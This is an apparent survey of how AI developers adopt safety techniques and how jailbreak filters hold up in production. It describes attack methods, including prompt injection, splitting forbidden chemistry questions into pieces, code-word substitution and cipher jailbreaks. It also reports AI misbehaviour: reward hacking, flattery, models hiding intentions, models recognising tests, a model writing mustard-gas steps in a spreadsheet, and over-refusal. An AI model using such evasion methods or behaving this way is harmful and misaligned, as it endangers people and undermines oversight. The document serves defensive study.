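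It is less clear how far this counts as adopting a *safety* technique. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. It did no better on tests of social bias, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI admitted that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse. The first part of the research to reach customers was better instruction-following, which they would happily pay for.

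The adoption date is also open to dispute. A version of InstructGPT had been on the API since January 2021, but OpenAI had trained it only on written demonstrations. Even the models of January 2022 used a "slightly different" method from the paper's, according to a footnote in the announcement. OpenAI's later index of its models describes several of the early ones as fine-tuned on demonstrations and on model answers that human raters had given top marks. This method uses human judgement but no reward model or reinforcement learning. The index lists both for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Counting only the full method as adoption would put the lag at five years and five months.

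In 2026 developers still rely on human ratings in post-training. Models trained on these ratings also learn to flatter the people who give them, so developers now have to test for flattery.

### The instruction hierarchy

A chatbot receives text from several parties. The business that builds the application writes a *system message* with general instructions, the user types requests, and tools such as web search return text from strangers. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that attacks such as prompt injection work because models give all of this text roughly the same authority, as if a computer ran every program with full administrator rights.

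To fix this, the team ranked the sources of instructions, with the system message at the top and tool output at the bottom, and trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fit with the higher-ranked ones. For compatible instructions, they used a model to split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained on the answer to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that planted instructions in search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the target model.

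The team, all at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a similar model that hadn't seen them. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack the team had deliberately left out of training, such as jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Describing the ranking in the system message worked far less well. The fine-tuned model kept its general abilities, but it more often refused harmless requests designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues were confident they could fix this with more data.

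*The Instruction Hierarchy* came out in April 2024. About three months later, on 18 July, OpenAI announced a small, cheap model as the first to apply the paper's method (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024).

The technique reached a product quickly partly because Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, was also one of the leads of GPT-4o mini, according to the model's credits. Nobody had to tell the team building the model about the finding. The original experiments had also used an OpenAI model and OpenAI's usual post-training, so little replication was needed. The safeguard was a set of extra examples for a stage of training that every new model goes through anyway.

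Customers also had a use for the technique. OpenAI suggested customer-support chatbots as one application of GPT-4o mini, and a business won't want a support bot that any user can persuade to disobey its instructions. One attack in the paper told a car-sales bot to ignore its instructions and sell the user a car for a dollar.

OpenAI adopted the instruction hierarchy quickly, but it was not a strong safeguard. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini within days of its release and found that the hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injections. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison passed on Rehberger's advice not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. OpenAI had reason to expect this weakness, since Wallace and colleagues had written that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful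 attacks.

OpenAI kept working on the method, and by March 2026 its models ranked instructions at four levels: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three difficulties in training models to follow this ranking. A model may fail a test because the instruction was too complicated, even though it understood the ranking. If another AI model assigns the rewards, it makes mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing nearly everything.

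OpenAI therefore built a training set from easy tasks that a short program can grade. A task might pair an instruction to answer only yes or no with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model write something else. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks in *IH-Challenge*. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. These gains came with modest declines on two other measures. The share of chats in which the model beat the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI described the trained model as internal and released the training set.

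Prompt injection remains unsolved. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026) describes the weakness behind it as documented in nearly every setting where companies deploy LLMs. The paper proposes ranking instructions in five levels and penalizing violations of those near the top more heavily during training.

### Inoculation prompting

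Models in training sometimes earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests it can see and fails on everything else. A model rewarded for this may go on to cheat after release. Developers could prevent this by closing every loophole in the tests, but that is expensive and perhaps impossible.

Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating, to the prompt during training. The developer leaves the request out when the model goes into use. This probably works because a model that cheats on request is only following instructions, so the training is less likely to teach it to cheat unasked.

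Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wrote one, and their team included researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and Redwood Research. Tan and colleagues (2025) wrote the other.

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small open model on coding answers that all cheated by hard-coding the expected result. They added instructions to the training prompts, such as one asking for code that would pass the visible test and fail on anything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training, apparently because it had learned the form of a good answer and some Python from the examples. The method also reduced flattery in a maths task, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern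 in restaurant reviews.

The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked much less well. The team found they could choose prompts in advance, because those that best brought out the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate best. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt brought out any cheating, probably because the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

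Few safeguards require so little extra work or computing. The developer adds a line of text to training prompts, collects no new data and runs nothing extra once the model is in use. When Wichers and colleagues applied the technique to data without any bad behaviour, performance didn't fall significantly, though in one setting the model became worse at following instructions.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in its real training environments and said that it had been using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. The measured lag is less than two months, but the real lag could be zero or negative, because Anthropic did not say when it started and its staff had co-written one of the October papers. Wichers and colleagues had tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning for later, so Anthropic had either extended the method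 to reinforcement learning very quickly or worked on both at once.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), citing Anthropic's documents, reports that the company used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The method is probably best used as a backup, because it doesn't remove the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, and the model behaved well by default. But telling it "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and even a prompt about writing *secure* code did so to some extent.

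*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide misbehaviour behind triggers in the context. A launch test without the trigger would then pass a model that still has the problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* tries to prevent users from entering the trigger. It replaces the English request with an invented token (the unit of text that a model reads), which the researchers train on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then remove the token from the finished model.

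More elaborate versions of a technique don't always work better. In a test with two training tasks, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that ordinary inoculation prompting outperformed the paper's own variant. Ordinary prompting also remained almost as effective when the researchers appended extra instructions to every prompt, while misbehaviour rose appreciably in the models trained with the newer method.

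Anthropic had a commercial reason to adopt the technique as well as a safety one, because a coding model that cheats on tests is a bad product.

### The rule about written reasoning

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the main experiment behind the warning that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if models behaved somewhat worse in the short run, so that the reasoning would stay useful for monitoring.

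OpenAI already had such a rule. When it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said that it could not train the model's reasoning to comply with company policy or please users, because it wanted to be able to read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI adopted the rule based on an argument, about six months before the experiment supplied evidence.

To adopt this safeguard, a developer has to give up an easy way to clean up reasoning that may be rude, confused or embarrassing, though it has no filter to build or computing to pay for. OpenAI avoided much of the problem of messy reasoning by showing users a summary instead of the raw text. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, which makes sense because rivals could train their own models on visible reasoning. Its commercial interest therefore happened to support the safeguard in this case.

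The rule has proved hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for breaking it several times by mistake ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). A broken filter may show up in complaints or blocked traffic, whereas a model whose reasoning was accidentally shaped by training may look better behaved, with monitors flagging fewer problems.

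Redwood Research describes related ways a developer can mislead itself. If it trains on examples that resemble its safety tests, the model may get better at recognising tests. If it discards models it catches cheating, the remaining ones may cheat in ways that are harder to catch. According to Redwood's post, Anthropic acknowledges that such problems can make its evaluations misleading. To adopt the rule in practice, a developer has to check every training environment repeatedly for unintended pressure, which is much more work than announcing the rule.

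### Text watermarking

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. A watermark makes the draw depend on a secret key, so the text reads normally but someone with the key can recognise it.

In a simple watermarking scheme, the key marks half of all tokens as "green" at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours green ones. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly carries the watermark. Short texts give weaker evidence, as do passages where the model has little choice of words, such as a quotation or a list of capital cities.

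Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a watermark for language models in a public lecture in November 2022 and said a colleague had built a prototype. In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the green-token scheme.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a watermarking tool ready for about a year without releasing it, and considered it 99.9% effective on long enough texts. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. In a public reply, OpenAI gave different reasons for its caution: people can remove the watermark by having another model reword the text, and the tool might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language.

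Google went ahead with text watermarking, announcing in May 2024 that SynthID would cover text from the Gemini chatbot, about 16 months after the Maryland paper. Google DeepMind didn't publish its own method until October 2024, so the lag measured from that paper is minus five months. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and runs them through a knockout tournament in which a secret key determines the winner of each match. The team tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no meaningful difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google also released the code.

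Google and OpenAI thus both had a workable watermark at about the same time, but only Google shipped one. A watermark changes only the last step of text generation and needs no retraining, so ease of insertion doesn't explain the difference. Google's trial measured whether people noticed a drop in quality, while OpenAI's survey asked whether they would leave if they knew about the watermark, so the two results can both be right. A student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay could find the text excellent and still switch to a rival to avoid detection.

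A law that binds every developer would remove this objection, but most disclosure laws have required little for text. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, requires hidden markings in generated images, video and audio, but not text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden metadata but only encourage watermarks. The metadata is lost when someone copies the text into another document.

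The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way where technically feasible. The original start date was August 2026. If regulators enforce this against everyone, a company that adds a watermark no longer has to fear losing European users to a rival without one. A company could still dispute what is feasible, citing OpenAI's point about rewording. The law also doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers, because they can switch the watermark off.

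### CaMeL and untrusted text

The instruction hierarchy makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions, and CaMeL limits the damage if the model obeys them anyway. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL's design in March 2025, building on an idea Willison had proposed two years earlier.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and email him a document. One model receives only the user's request, which is trusted, and writes a short program to search the notes, extract the address, and send the document. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address, but it has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can at most make it return a wrong address. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks a policy, for example that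 only people who already have access to the document may receive it. If the address belongs to someone without access, the software blocks the email or asks the user.

This gives a kind of protection that training can't. Rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker, because no wording can change the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up on using the design in companies, compares it with sandboxing, which restricts what a system as a whole may do. A sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL checks each message based on where its contents came from.

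On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style jobs for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, which customers or developers have to pay for.

Some of the loss comes from the design. A program written in advance suits a request whose steps are clear from the start, but works very badly for one like "do whatever Bob's email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the policies. If these are too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission, and people who see the same question 30 times a day tend to click yes without reading it. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited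 from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simpler loops and conditions.

Google partly adopted CaMeL for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. It described the agent's security in December 2025, about nine months after the CaMeL paper, and named CaMeL as part of the inspiration. A separate model checks each action the agent proposes. This model sees only a description of the action, never the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Chrome borrowed CaMeL's separation between trusted and untrusted text but kept a planner that reads web pages. That loses CaMeL's guarantee but lets the agent react to what it finds, as a browsing agent has to.

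### Comparing the six cases

| Technique | First paper | First documented use | Lag | Who did the research | Main cost | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022, OpenAI | 4 years 7 months | OpenAI and DeepMind | 40 contractors; under 2% of GPT-3's training compute | Customers preferred the result |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024, OpenAI | 3 months | OpenAI | Some refusals of harmless requests | An author helped lead the product; businesses wanted it |
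| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025, Anthropic | Under 2 months, perhaps negative | Anthropic, Redwood Research and others | A line of text in training prompts | Very cheap; reward hacking also harms the product |
| No penalties on written reasoning | March 2025 | September 2024, OpenAI | Minus 6 months | OpenAI | Constant checking of training | Little to build; raw reasoning stays hidden anyway |
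| Text watermarking | January 2023 | May 2024, Google | 16 months; OpenAI's tool still unreleased in August 2024 | University of Maryland; OpenAI and Google separately | Possible loss of users | OpenAI feared losing users to rivals |
| CaMeL | March 2025 | December 2025, Google, in part | 9 months for the partial use | Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich | About one task in twelve; nearly three times the tokens | Agents need redesigning and lose flexibility |

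In-house authorship seems to shorten the lag from paper to product. A developer's own staff had worked on the three techniques with the shortest lags, and it is easy to see how this saved time with the instruction hierarchy. But in-house authorship can't explain why some techniques succeeded and others didn't, because developers' staff worked on all six, and OpenAI still held back its own watermark.

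Commercial benefit distinguishes the cases better. Learning from human preferences, the instruction hierarchy and inoculation prompting all improved something that customers pay for. The watermark offered most ChatGPT users nothing and would have annoyed some of them. CaMeL offers customers valuable protection from attacks, but they notice a failed task immediately and may never know about an attack it stopped.

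Watermarking gives the best evidence for this because Google and OpenAI worked on similar techniques at about the same time. But the two companies differ in many ways. Google runs a search engine, for instance, so it has its own reasons to want to recognise AI-written text.

How easily a technique can be added to a product also matters, though less consistently. Developers quickly adopted a line in a prompt and some extra training examples, but they have only partly adopted a design that requires rebuilding the agent. OpenAI didn't use a watermark, even though it is also easy to add. A technique probably has to be easy enough to add before anyone asks whether the company wants it.

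These six cases don't prove that commercial benefit causes adoption, because coincidences are common in so small a sample. A factor that has nothing to do with adoption but is present in four of the six cases has a one in fifteen chance of matching the four adopted techniques exactly. It is easy to think of ten such factors, and someone who examines ten has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match.

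The selection of cases is a bigger problem. These histories depend on written records, and developers write most about the safeguards that they invented and are proud of. If developers adopted ten of 100 in-house findings and ten of 100 university findings, but documented nine of the in-house adoptions and three of the others, a historian would wrongly conclude that in-house findings are adopted three times as often. Techniques that every developer ignored are almost entirely missing. A different choice of successes might also support a different conclusion. For example, Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that Anthropic trains from written rules, and activation probes, which read signals inside a model, both add computation every time the model runs.

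Deciding to adopt a technique may also help make it practical. Ouyang and colleagues reported a low alignment tax partly because they had worked to lower it. Once a company decides to use a technique, its engineers work on making it more efficient and easier to use, and a few years later it looks as if it had always been an easy choice. Nobody has put that kind of effort into most of the rejected ideas, so they may look less practical than they could be.

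A fairer test would take every safety paper from one month of 2024, say, and track what happened to each, including those nobody used.

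## Trials of safeguards under production conditions

A safeguard faces harder conditions in a product than in most papers. A test prompt may be a paragraph long, while a customer can paste in an entire code repository. Traffic changes as the developer adds customers, languages and features. Attackers notice when a filter blocks them and try something else. Users expect an answer to start appearing almost at once, so a filter can't wait until the model finishes writing. It also has to read every request, and nearly all are harmless, so even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block many harmless requests.

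A new kind of task can weaken a safeguard. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 operate a graphical interface, the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas in an Excel spreadsheet, though it rarely or never gave such instructions in text-only conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the previous model had the same weakness and nobody had noticed.

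### False alarms at scale

Suppose a developer receives ten million harmless requests and 1,000 dangerous ones a day. If its filter blocks 0.4% of the harmless requests and 95% of the dangerous ones, it will block 40,000 harmless requests and 950 dangerous ones each day. About 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and reviewing each one by hand for a minute would take more than 680 hours of work a day.

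False alarms also affect some users more than others. A filter for chemical weapons will rarely block a request for a cake recipe, but it may block questions from chemistry students. If all 40,000 false alarms were among 200,000 daily questions about chemistry, the filter would block one in five of those questions.

A developer can raise the score at which the filter blocks a request so that it blocks fewer harmless ones, but then more attacks get through. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer needs a better filter, which is usually larger and more expensive. Anthropic spent at least a year on this problem.

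### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong, so getting one answer by luck isn't much help.

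The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without the usual training to refuse writes example requests and answers for each category, and software varies these by translating them, rewording them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The team trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer. Users can see text immediately because the classifier doesn't have to wait for the complete answer. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

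Anthropic then invited 405 people to try to jailbreak a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got all ten answers in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

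The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would be 4.4 million of the ten million harmless requests in the example. That rate was too high for a commercial product, so the team built a second version and narrowed its scope to chemical weapons. This version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

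These results come from different systems. The bounty hunters spent thousands of hours testing the version that was too annoying to use, and did not test the one that was practical to run. The refusal figure is also imprecise, because 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations. The usual margin of error runs from about 0.2% to 0.55%, or 21,000 to 55,000 people a day in the example. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry.

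The bounty programme exposed an error in the software around the filter that no test of the classifiers alone would have found. For a time, the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. In some of the better reports, participants also exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that gained points for their length.

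In May 2025, about four months after the paper, Anthropic put Constitutional Classifiers into use with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as the first deployment of a stricter standard in the company's policy. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, without having determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it. It released Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model launched at the same time, under the older, looser standard. It also exempted some users from the classifiers, which is one way to deal with false alarms among people who have a good reason to ask.

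### Cutting the cost

The 2025 paper described the system's costs as compatible with deployment. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, said the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

More testing had also broken the safeguard. In 695,000 attempts against a version with practical thresholds, testers found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work.

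Attackers used two main methods. They could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering it through a computer program, and ask the model to put it together. Or they could have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for the chemicals, so that a classifier checking only the answer would find nothing harmful. Such methods make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another.

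Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of traffic to the expensive one. Many false alarms from the cheaper classifier are acceptable, because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

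Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal calculations. The model already does these calculations, so the probe adds very little computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combined the two scores.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
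|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most solid result. The final system costs about a twenty-ninth as much as the older pair of classifiers. The paper's headline figure, a fortyfold saving, compares the final system with the more expensive single classifier. If the older pair added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system adds about 0.8%.

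The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. If it were only as strong as the older pair, testers would have found between three and four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and there is about a 12% chance they would have found one or none. If it were only as strong as the version that first runs a classifier that uses little compute, they would have found about one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounties between some of the trials.

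The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but its own measurement of the older design gave 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore can't come from the new design. It probably comes from different thresholds, training data and lists of forbidden content. Whatever the cause, users get fewer false alarms. On ten million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.05% produces 5,000 instead of 38,000.

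Lower costs change which models a developer can afford to guard. A filter that adds almost a quarter to the cost of every answer makes sense for a company's most dangerous model but is hard to justify for a cheaper one that may not need it. At under 1%, leaving the filter on is easier than deciding whether the model needs it. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the new system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose predecessor, Sonnet 4, had gone without the stricter standard in May. Cost can't have been the only reason for the change, since Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. The run was a *shadow deployment*, in which the filter scores real conversations without acting on them. This is a good way to count false alarms, but it can't show how users would react to refusals or how attackers would adapt to the filter.

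With similar engineering work, the safety tax of OpenAI's new monitoring might fall too.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published its own work on probes in the same month. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A simple probe multiplies each list by a set of learned weights and averages the results:

score = σ((1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b)

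Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and n is the number of tokens. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers introduced such probes in 2016 to study what models represent internally. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to use them to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

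They found that the averaging fails on long inputs. Suppose each harmful token adds 10 to the sum and each harmless one subtracts 1. Ten harmful tokens in a prompt of 100 give an average of +0.1, which pushes the probe towards an alarm. The same ten tokens in a prompt of 900,000 give an average of almost −1, so the probe misses the attack. The team's long test prompts were about that size, because Gemini accepts roughly a million tokens and people give it whole code repositories.

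Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory. The team therefore redesigned the probe and kept training it on short prompts.

They first considered using the highest token score instead of the average. This catches a short attack in a long text, but it gives harmless text more chances to set off an alarm. If one harmless token in a million happens to score high, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. They chose instead to slide a ten-token window along the prompt, take a weighted average of the scores in each window, and use the highest average, so that a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

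| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single token | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The chosen probe performed about as well as filters made from full language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues then had it pass uncertain cases to a language model, as Anthropic had done. This combination sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone, though the margins of error are wide.

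Every developer has to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, and the measured error depends on that choice. To set the probe's threshold, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. This is sensible when attacks are rare, but it means a probe can score well overall and still miss a large share of some kinds of attack. The chosen probe had an overall error of 2.6%, but it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more expensive filter, missed 34% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

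Google used these findings when it put probes into the versions of Gemini that customers use. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. The probes can make routine misuse harder with very little extra computation, but other safeguards have to handle determined attackers.

Anthropic reported better results against attackers than Google did, but the two trials had different tasks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that Anthropic's system checks the answer as well as the request, and that Google took on the harder subject. Google's subject is harder because a request to find security holes in code may come from the person who has to fix them.

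### Patching after the first attack

If every filter eventually fails, a developer can also try to repair it quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a handful of successful attacks. Quick repair mattered because people had publicly broken some of the best earlier defences within hours of release.

The team collected six kinds of jailbreak, such as forbidden requests in cipher and conversations that escalate gradually. A language model wrote variations on a single successful example of each kind, with up to 1,000 attempts per kind, and the team used these to retrain the filter that checks incoming requests. Retraining cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered attacks that the filter hadn't seen, such as Morse code where the example had used another cipher,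 by a factor of more than 15. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Adding the full set of variations cut the share of attacks that the retrained filter let through from 12% to about 1.3%. Simpler patches generalised less well. Text-matching rules written by a model worked well on attacks like the examples but much less well on altered ones.

"Rapid" in this study refers to the number of examples, since the benchmark doesn't measure time. A real company has to notice the jailbreak, then test and release the patch. If attackers use a jailbreak 1,000 times a day and these steps take eight days, 8,000 attacks succeed before the patch arrives. Peng and colleagues accept that this is tolerable only when each success does little damage.

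Anthropic has since built part of this approach into its products. The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 included more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the conversation. A developer would get its first examples of a jailbreak this way. Peng and Mrinank Sharma, who both worked on the study, also worked on both versions of Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reported that they could quickly adapt their classifiers when they noticed weaknesses during development.

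The 2026 trials also show where patching stops working. If a classifier sees only the model's answer, and the answer uses the names of food flavourings in place of chemicals, training on more examples won't help it identify the chemicals. Anthropic had to redesign the classifier to see the request as well, which was expensive at first. All the altered attacks in the 2024 study were variants of attacks the filter had already seen. Developers can plan to patch such variants within days, but should expect a new kind of attack to take much longer.

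### What single-prompt tests miss

The value of a trial depends on the attacks it uses. The simplest test sends one prompt and counts refusals. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on what such tests leave out. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds kind on its own, but the whole conversation makes it clear that the user is preparing a romance scam.

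Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that the conversation can take a different course each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also wants developers to count unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test of refusals but would be no use to someone in a crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's advice for biology and cybersecurity that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal".

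The networking company Cisco had measured the difference in May by testing 15 models from five developers with both single prompts and conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with one prompt and 73% over a conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose about ninefold to nearly 25%. For Anthropic's Claude models, it rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

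Some of this rise may come from extra chances to fail, as with repeated prompt injections. A model that fails in 3% of its replies would fail in 14% of five-reply conversations. But a buyer couldn't correct single-prompt scores by a constant factor, because the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34% with single prompts to 8% in conversations, the lowest of all 15 models. A customer who chose a model by its single-prompt score would have rejected Nova 2 Lite.

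Longer tests produce more conversations than people can read, so developers use other models to grade them. Anthropic cautions that such a grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests in which models had internet access.

### Who runs the trials

Anthropic and Google each tested their own filters, and each wrote the questions, decided what counted as a success and set the thresholds. Outsiders can't easily repeat the most useful measurements, because these require access to private traffic and, for probes, to the model's internals.

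Most of the bounty hunters came from outside Anthropic, and the British AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI all attacked versions of the newer system. It matters who does the testing. In Anthropic's bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the version that runs a lightweight classifier first. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

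Developers have also tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI also tested Anthropic's. The tests were run with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off, which is reasonable for studying a model's own tendencies but doesn't measure how well those safeguards work.

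An outside critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, makes the related argument that companies publish strong-looking results from tests of dangerous capabilities but usually don't explain why these results indicate safety. The filter trials are better in this respect because a false-alarm rate on real traffic is easy to interpret.

These filters are all meant to stop human attackers. Trials of safeguards against a model's own misconduct are also complicated by models' ability to recognise tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

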